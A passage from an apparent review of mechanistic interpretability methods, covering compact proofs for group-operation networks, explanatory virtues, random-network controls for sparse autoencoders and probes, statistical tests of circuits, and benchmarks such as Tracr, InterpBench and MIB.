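Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, first asked whether those interventions could have settled the matter. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) They repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use, so the coset explanation must be wrong there. Accuracy nevertheless changed in much the same way:

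| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of l(x) only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of l(x) and r(y) | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

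Wu and colleagues then looked for what both accounts had left out. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU functions multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the neurons use these particular values, although many others would also cancel at the right moments, and they had not mentioned the bias. The missing structure turned out to be geometric. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space, and in that space there are five evenly spaced points that every matrix ρ(x) merely shuffles. (With four items instead of five, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) For each ordered pair of points b and b′, the network has one or more neurons with, up to scaling,

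l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′,

where a is a direction that all these neurons share.

Both earlier observations follow from these formulas. All three numbers are combinations of the entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. r(y) depends only on where ρ(y) moves b′, so it is constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. The formulas also show that the sum over neurons depends only on how z differs from xy, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every input.

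The new account also explains a puzzling finding in the earlier data, that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The other representation needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one, because the smallest set of points it shuffles has 10 members instead of 5.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program with four steps:

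1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the right answer's lead in the ideal network. One run is enough because the lead is always the same.
3. Calculate how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but its lower bound was 0% for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 pairs. A similar program based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues report no separate program for the explanation by Chughtai and colleagues, but say that they could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

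The new explanation did not apply to 45 networks, because the direction a varied between neurons or some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues discovered many of these exceptions from the low bounds, after failing to prove anything about those networks. In the other 55 networks, the average bound was 91.7%.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence. Advocates of a different explanation wrote that program, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. All 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier papers described, but the new explanation covers only about half of these networks, and a smaller share for some other groups. It did not apply to 78% of the networks that learned to combine only the even permutations of five items.

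Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it. With interventions, a failure is strong evidence against an explanation and a success is only weak evidence for it, so the two kinds of test complement each other. Lan and colleagues use the dispute as their main argument for auditing. They say the two accounts could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent. The analysis by Wu and colleagues suggests another reason: both teams described individual neurons correctly, but neither worked out how the neurons combine.

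The times also leave out a separate search that first labels every neuron with its representation and its points. Wu and colleagues ran this search several times for each network and kept the result with the best bound. This can't produce a false bound, but the 0.75 seconds measures only how long the explanation takes to check.

### The distance to language models

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token texts. Checking them all by brute force is impossible, and a proof that goes through triples of tokens would still have more than 10^14 cases. Short proofs would therefore be much more valuable for language models than for the small networks, where they save only a few seconds or minutes. But language models have many layers, and unexplained errors can build up across them.

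A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for continuing a news article well. We could instead prove a bound on the model's loss over a precisely defined set of texts, but Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful bounds on loss even for their permutation networks.

In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi described scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem. They cited planned work on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations, which would shrink the unexplained remainder. The proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, and we would have to check separately how much that network differed from the original.

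### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up the more general question of which of two competing explanations we should prefer. They collect criteria from four schools of thought in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. Here E is an explanation and P is probability:

| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(the data that E was meant to explain, given E) |
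| Simplicity | The number of things E refers to, the length of E in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates E (lower is better in each case) |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data, given E) |
| Unification | The expected value of log [P(all the data together, given E) / the product of P(each data point, given E)] |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit to E increases log(accuracy) − complexity |

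The last criterion, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter makes a testable prediction, but we could replace the characters without changing that prediction. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary because every detail affects what it predicts.

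For example, suppose an explanation predicts a network's output on 1,000 inputs, with 64 possible outputs. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%, and it is wrong 10 times. Adding an exception for one error makes the explanation about 16 bits longer, with 10 bits to specify the input and 6 to specify the right output. The logarithm of its accuracy improves by only 12.6 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding. A single 30-bit rule that corrected all 10 errors would gain 126 bits, so it would be worth adding. The formula therefore discourages patching an explanation case by case but allows short rules that correct many errors.

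The choice of simplicity measure can also change which explanation is preferred. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers usually treat a description with fewer active features as simpler. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 features and needs 4 of them to describe an activation, while another has a million and needs 3. Identifying one feature takes about 10 bits in the first dictionary and about 20 in the second. If recording each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the description with 4 features has a total length of 72 bits, and the one with 3 features has a length of 84. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching to description length as the measure solved three problems with sparse autoencoders, including how to choose the size of the dictionary and how to stop features from splitting into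 ever narrower ones.

### How four methods scored

Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four methods on each virtue as good, moderate or poor, without adding the grades up into a ranking. Their assessments differ most on these points:

- *Clustering*, which groups similar inputs or activations and describes a typical member of each group, is testable and can be simple, but it gives no causal account of the computation.
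- *Sparse autoencoders* explain part of the network and can contribute to a causal account. Their explanations may be easy to vary, because some features have little effect on the output and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification.
- *Circuits* give a causal account and make testable predictions. However, researchers usually study them one at a time, without asking how circuits for related tasks fit together or whether general laws govern them.
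- *Compact proofs* do well on causal detail and on being hard to vary. They are also the only method with even a moderate grade for appealing to general laws.

Compact proofs do well because the bound measures accuracy, and the amount of computation needed to check the bound serves as a measure of simplicity. The method also favors precise explanations, because a vague one doesn't let the program skip any computation.

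There are three reasons to treat these grades with caution. First, Jaburi is also an author of the compact proof for permutation networks. Second, the comparison is uneven, because the other three methods produce explanations, while compact proofs evaluate explanations found by other means. Third, the computation needed to check a proof is not the same as the length of the explanation. In the experiment on finding the largest of four numbers, a better way of combining bounds doubled the proved accuracy while the basic explanation stayed the same.

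### Weighing and computing the virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the virtues can conflict. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, but let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals. In the permutation networks, for example, the earlier observations hold for all 100 networks, while the new explanation gives much more information about roughly half of them. Someone who wants to know what such networks have in common could reasonably prefer the earlier observations, and someone who has to vouch for one particular network would prefer the new explanation. The framework helps them identify what they disagree about, but it doesn't determine who is right.

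Most of the formulas are also hard to apply. To calculate accuracy, we need an explanation that assigns a probability to every output, and "heads 1.5 and 1.6 complete repeated patterns" does not. The length of an explanation in bits depends on what we assume the reader already knows. For example, a mathematician understands the word "representation", but anyone else would need several pages of explanation. No general procedure can find the shortest program that generates an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question, and they graded the four methods with a written rubric instead of the formulas.

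A more basic problem is that the formula for unification can give a vaguer explanation a higher score. Suppose one explanation is that a network always outputs the largest number, and another is that it either always outputs the largest or always outputs the smallest, with equal probability. For two inputs, the first explanation gives each output a probability of 1, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The second gives each output a probability of 1/2, and also gives the pair a probability of 1/2, because the same rule applies to both. The ratio is therefore 2, which is worth 1 bit. The second explanation scores higher even though the first accounts for both outputs with a single definite rule. The framework's measure of precision, which adds unification to the ability to predict single outputs, is still higher for the first explanation, at 0 bits against −1. The problem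 arises only if we treat unification as a virtue in its own right.

Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension framework, with a protocol for combining the results, that is closer to the experimental tests for circuits than to the philosophy of science. In practice, this means that a computer can calculate all six diagnostics in CircuitKIT, the software that grew out of the framework. Patching and ablation correspond roughly to accuracy, and the test on a related task to fruitfulness. But none of the six measures how long or complicated an explanation is, so a circuit that keeps most of the model can still get a perfect patching score. The list of virtues, in turn, leaves out CircuitKIT's comparison with random circuits, so an explanation could score well on accuracy even if an arbitrary one would do just as well.

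## Comparing an explanation with chance

A score means little until we know what a meaningless explanation would get on the same test. In Redwood's bracket experiment, a program that ignored the brackets would have recovered 87%, more than the full explanation did. The problem is especially serious for written descriptions of neurons and features, because software can now produce and score millions of them, most of which nobody reads.

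### Scoring written descriptions

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description of neurons in 2023. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads some text together with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "words about ships".
2. A language model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

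Suppose the real activations on the four words of "The old ship sank" are 0, 0, 8 and 5. The model might predict 0, 0, 9 and 3 when given the explanation "words about ships", and these predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the real activations. It might predict 0, 9, 0 and 0 when given "adjectives", for a correlation of −0.55.

Later methods cost less because the model only has to answer yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the model uses the description to predict whether a feature was active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activated the feature. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI, a research group that released software for this, estimated that interpreting 1.5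 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

Low scores are ambiguous, and high scores turned out to be ambiguous too. A low score may mean that the feature is meaningless or that the model that wrote the description missed the pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes scores that do not need a description.

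### Features of an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored features from networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
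|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised | All weights are random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but the embeddings and the output matrix keep their trained values |
| Initial | The weights are those from before the first training step |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it appears |

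For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The three versions without trained layers scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The pattern was similar for detection and for autoencoders trained on ten times as much data.

The noise control suggests why, because it is the only version in which a token has no fixed vector. In a randomised model, "Stark" still enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to detect. One feature from layer 20 of a fully randomised model responds to "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Features like this are easy to describe, although the automatic description of this one instead referred to people or entities with authority over something.

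Heap and colleagues then measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, while in the randomised ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In its randomised versions, descriptions tended to be worse for features that responded to more tokens. Training therefore makes a difference that isn't visible in the average score. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

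Most replies in one forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the score rather than the autoencoders. One commenter noted that single-token features are the easiest to describe. Another quoted a 2023 Anthropic control that used a one-layer model with random weights. That model also had many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest, and they concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. This is a good defence of the features that respond to many tokens, but it does not make the average score good evidence, and Heap and colleagues had argued for little more than that.

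A second kind of control is harder to answer in this way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and makes part of the *autoencoder* random, by fixing either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they activate. These baselines did about as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
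| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Single-token features might explain the first row, but they don't explain the third as easily. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This makes it less likely that the scores are the only problem, though some are certainly unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the standard test suite for noise between repeated runs, agreement with known features, and ability to tell better autoencoders from worse ones. Two of the suite's measures failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them.

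### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% threshold, for example, about 500 regions would pass by chance.

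*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same weakness and needs a statistical remedy. Researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, report its uncertainty, and test it against a stated alternative, the null hypothesis. The simplest null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would give an equally good result. To test it, researchers apply the same method to many random networks and calculate

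p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and enough information about the word survives random layers for a probe to detect it. Beating chance was therefore weak evidence that BERT computes anything about sentiment. It may still do so, and its lead over the random networks was larger in later layers.

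The third experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of null hypothesis. Earlier research found that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that the model has something like a map. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe on the output of randomised layers still explained about 38%. The real network's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones. Because the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, this comparison measures only what the layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would measure what training adds, and might make the same probe look much more impressive.

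Other options are to shuffle the labels, randomise a single block, or use a partly trained copy of the network. Several of these need no more than one run of the model, so compute is not a good reason to leave them out. *The Dead Salmons* still regards beating a random network as a low bar. For example, the Clock formula reached 75% in the Pizza network and would probably have reached less in a random network, so the informative comparison there was with the rival formula.

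### Circuits against random circuits

For circuits, we can keep the trained network and randomise the choice of components instead. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed five tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so the right circuit was known. The other four were for induction, docstrings, indirect objects, and completing a range of years.

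In three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, and the circuit passes unless the data refute this:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the full model between 40% and 60% of the time | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | After the circuit is disabled, the model's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's | Both compiled circuits, induction |
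| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant ones | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstrings |

Shi and colleagues measured how much an irrelevant connection matters by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. The circuits for indirect objects and for years failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or 50% in the years circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

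Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 7 of 10 prompts. That could easily happen if the true rate were 60%, so the circuit passes. If it outscores the model on 700 of 1,000 prompts, it fails. A researcher can therefore help a circuit pass by testing it on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored a thousandth of a logit below the model would fail, while one that scored 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass.

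The other two tests reverse the burden of proof. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is *not* clearly better than random ones, and the circuit passes only if the data refute it:

- *Sufficiency*: the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. The circuits for indirect objects and years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Those for induction and docstrings passed against random circuits with 30%.
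- *Partial necessity*: the null hypothesis is that disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random one at most 90% of the time. All four discovered circuits passed when the random connections came from outside the circuit. When they came from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed.

Beating a random circuit that has 90% of the connections is less impressive than it sounds, because the random circuit is likely to be missing something important. If a task needs 50 particular connections and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit includes all 50 only about once in 200 draws. In the necessity test, disabling the circuit did more damage than disabling the whole model on the indirect-object and years tasks. This happened when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt but not when they were zeros, so Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone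 is not enough to judge a circuit.

Random circuits are also a useful check on software that searches for high-scoring circuits. *MechRL* applied a trained agent to seven behaviours absent from its training. The agent kept between 480 and 1,175 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections. For every behaviour, a random set of the same size scored 0.00. Disabling the agent's circuit left between −0.05 and 0.04 of the behaviour. The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components earlier researchers had named for six of the behaviours.

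The agreement with earlier research is the most impressive of these results, because the reward was not based on those components. The difficulty of beating the random comparison depends on where the random connections come from. For the circuit with 628 connections, a random draw of the same size from the whole model would include any given connection about 2% of the time. But the agent started from a list of 3,000 connections that another method had already ranked as important. A draw from that list would include any given connection on it 21% of the time, and would better test what the agent itself contributes.

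### Matched controls for ablations

Similar controls can show whether the damage from an ablation is unusual. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined GPT-2 Small on a simple copying task, where the model reads four words and then has to complete a repetition of them. The study began with a bug in existing code. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream, and the code zeroed part of the result after the mixing, which removed a bit of every head. The effects it measured barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

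Huang then selected the five heads whose correct ablation did the most damage on half of the prompts, and measured the damage on the other half. This separation matters because the five largest of 144 noisy measurements will look large even if no head is special. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads:

| Heads ablated | Average loss in log-probability of the right word |
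|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the control sets did as much damage as the selected heads, so p was 0.001 for both comparisons. But the selected heads also mattered for arithmetic. When Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying, the selected heads no longer differed clearly from random ones (p = 0.078), and a larger run weakened the result further (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed this test.

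The controls therefore show that the five heads matter, but not what they do. Three of them are in the first layer, where no head can perform induction by the usual two-layer mechanism. Someone who saw only the p-value of 0.001 on a copying task might well have called them induction heads.

### How much a score can vary

A result that clearly beats chance could still change with a new sample of prompts. *The Dead Salmons* cites an analysis which found that the circuits EAP-IG identifies vary with minor experimental choices. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating an analysis on resampled data and reporting the spread of the results. If a connection appears in 95 of 100 repetitions, we can be fairly confident that the method would select it again, but if it appears in only 40, a diagram that shows it as part of *the* circuit is misleading.

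For a single score, statistics provides an error bound. If a score lies between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the average over n random tests is within

√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the true value. About 740 interchange interventions are enough to know an accuracy to within 0.05. The formula assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. In practice, people check the result as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, and every check is another opportunity for a lucky streak.

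Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses bounds that hold at every check at once. The simplest version allows a smaller probability of error at each step, so that the total never exceeds 5%. After 740 tests it guarantees the accuracy only to within about 0.11, and it needs about 4,200 tests to reach 0.05. A more complex version takes advantage of scores that vary little, and reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

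The method also lets researchers look for failures without biasing the score. Suppose one type of swap makes up 1% of the intended tests and often fails. A researcher can raise its share to about half and still estimate the original score by taking a weighted average, with a weight of about 0.02 for each of these swaps and about 2 for each of the others. Asiaee applied the method to simplified image classifiers and to circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. The method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

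These bounds cover only sampling error. A researcher still has to choose which interventions count, and the score can change considerably depending on whether a test swaps each internal value with a probability of 10% or 50%. A precise score can also be worthless, since the untrained Pythia models that reached 100% on interchange interventions would have passed certification easily.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

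Many explanations can fit the same score, even when it is far above chance and known precisely. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

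The main example used by Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.4 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

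Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. The team wrote down two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Readings of circuits (median) | Matches for algorithms (median) |
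|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one reading of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because they had less spare capacity.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. They count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, and some circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. A function with four possible inputs also leaves very little to explain. But the problem also occurs beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this is still weak evidence about language models, where nobody can count the alternatives.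 The many ACDC circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for one copying task are more direct evidence, although those circuits shared a core that accounted for most of their performance.

Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. If two parts, A and B, are interchangeable, "A does it" and "B does it" are equally faithful and equally simple. *The Dead Salmons* shows, for one such case, that disabling each part separately in the intact network can refute both explanations and leave "either is enough". When no available test can distinguish between the candidate explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

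Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody needs to choose between them. But rival explanations of a network often agree only on the tests researchers have run so far. For example, an engineer who believed that only one part of the network produced a dangerous behaviour might remove that part and expect the behaviour to stop, but another part would keep it going.

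## Testing against planted mechanisms and shared benchmarks

Nobody could say which of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network was right, because training produced the network without showing how it works. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network that contains a mechanism they chose, then checking whether an interpretability method finds it. Such networks can also test the criteria used to judge explanations. A measure of circuit quality should at least score the planted circuit above a worse one, but Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit sometimes scores higher on faithfulness.

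### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

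The letter-counting network that Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations runs a program of this sort. The program first marks every "x" with a 1 and then averages the marks so far:

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr compiles it roughly as follows:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations, and list the values that each operation can produce.
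2. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
3. Assign the parts to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
4. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and write out the weights.

The resulting stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the proportion. An MLP computes the mark and an attention head computes the proportion, so we know what a correct explanation should include.

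Tracr networks look very different from networks trained by gradient descent. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas ordinary networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Tracr networks attend to positions in an all-or-nothing way and often have more layers than they need. A search method that kept every component with nonzero weights would do well on Tracr networks but be useless on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but this does not make the idle components active.

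### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to contain known circuits. Of the 86 small transformers in the collection, 85 contain circuits from Tracr programs, and the other contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

They built on an earlier method that turns the interchange intervention into a training target. The network is penalised whenever a swap inside the circuit gives a different output from the same swap in the program. But this puts no constraint on the rest of the network. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in one step. The network has a component A that computes 3x + 2, but also components B and C that compute x and −x, and its output is the sum of all three. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the swaps give these results:

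| Component swapped | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| A (in the circuit) | 14 | 14 |
| B (outside the circuit) | 5 | 8 |

The older method doesn't include swaps of components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added these swaps and penalized any change they caused in the output. They also gave each layer up to four attention heads so that some would lie outside the circuit, since Tracr usually needs only one or two. They trained until every swap on the validation data had the right result.

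To check that the networks use their circuits, the team measured how often swapping each component changed the output in the 16 main networks. Components in the circuit had large effects, and the others had almost none. In networks trained by the older method, many components outside the circuit mattered too. Mean ablation gave the same result for the new networks, but under zero ablation, components outside the circuit also had an effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Zero ablation probably gave a different result because the new penalty applies only to changes. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant that the network relies on, and only zero ablation removes it.

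The networks are more realistic than Tracr's. The weights in the layer the team examined had nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network. When the team ran ACDC on 11 tasks and ablated everything ACDC rejected, the remaining accuracy was closer to the pattern in normally trained networks than Tracr's was. However, the planted networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. This may put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have elsewhere.

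The collection separated methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC did better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components, although the two had seemed about equal on circuits found by hand. The effect size was 0.742, so a randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about three times out of four. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that the two were equally good on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

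### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most researchers want to know which methods work on language models, where nobody has planted a mechanism. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared test for this, using GPT-2 Small and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

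In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. It replaces the activations outside each circuit with those from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. The benchmark fixes these inputs in advance, so it tests every method with the same replacements. This makes the comparison fair but does not show that the replacements are the right ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

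Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, on the scale where the fully ablated network scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The benchmark summarises the circuits in two ways:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its failures. They can disagree, as in this invented example with four evenly spaced sizes:

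| | Faithfulness, from smallest to largest circuit | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Method B | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8, 1.4 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Method B has the higher CPR because its larger circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. CMD counts this excess as an error.

In the original results, methods that score connections did better than those that score whole components, and EAP-IG did better than plain EAP. The BlackboxNLP workshop then used the benchmark for a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the best results on CPR. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially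 well on CMD. The organisers saw no clear winner, because the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

Later results follow the same pattern. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains importance scores instead of estimating them from gradients, ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6. That is a good score only on CPR, where it means that the circuits scored, on average, 5.6 times as far above the fully ablated network as the full model does. They are therefore poor descriptions of how strongly the model prefers its answers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found the same overshoot in the indirect-object circuits that *Matryoshka attribution* published for GPT-2, and its own method beat those circuits on CMD. On Llama 3.1, a method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had a better CMD than every method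 in the original benchmark on three of five tasks.

### Sparse autoencoder features and ordinary dimensions

The second track tests how well methods locate a variable inside a model, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. A method translates a hidden vector into features and selects the ones that are supposed to hold the variable. The benchmark then swaps those features between inputs and measures interchange intervention accuracy. Another task in this track covers the country, continent and language of cities.

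Sparse autoencoders are one source of such features. These are some of the scores for Gemma-2, averaged over layers and test sets:

| What the method swaps | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 48% | 44% | 29% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% | 51% | 32% |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 75% | 77% | 31% |

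Mueller and colleagues concluded that autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden vector. The one exception they report is the continent in Gemma-2, where the features scored 72% in the best layer, compared with 71% for the ordinary dimensions.

The comparison between the second and third rows is fair, since in both cases training only selects from a fixed set. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it shapes its directions to fit the variable. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders to isolate a variable we have already named, but weaker evidence against using them to discover variables nobody had thought of, because the benchmark doesn't test discovery.

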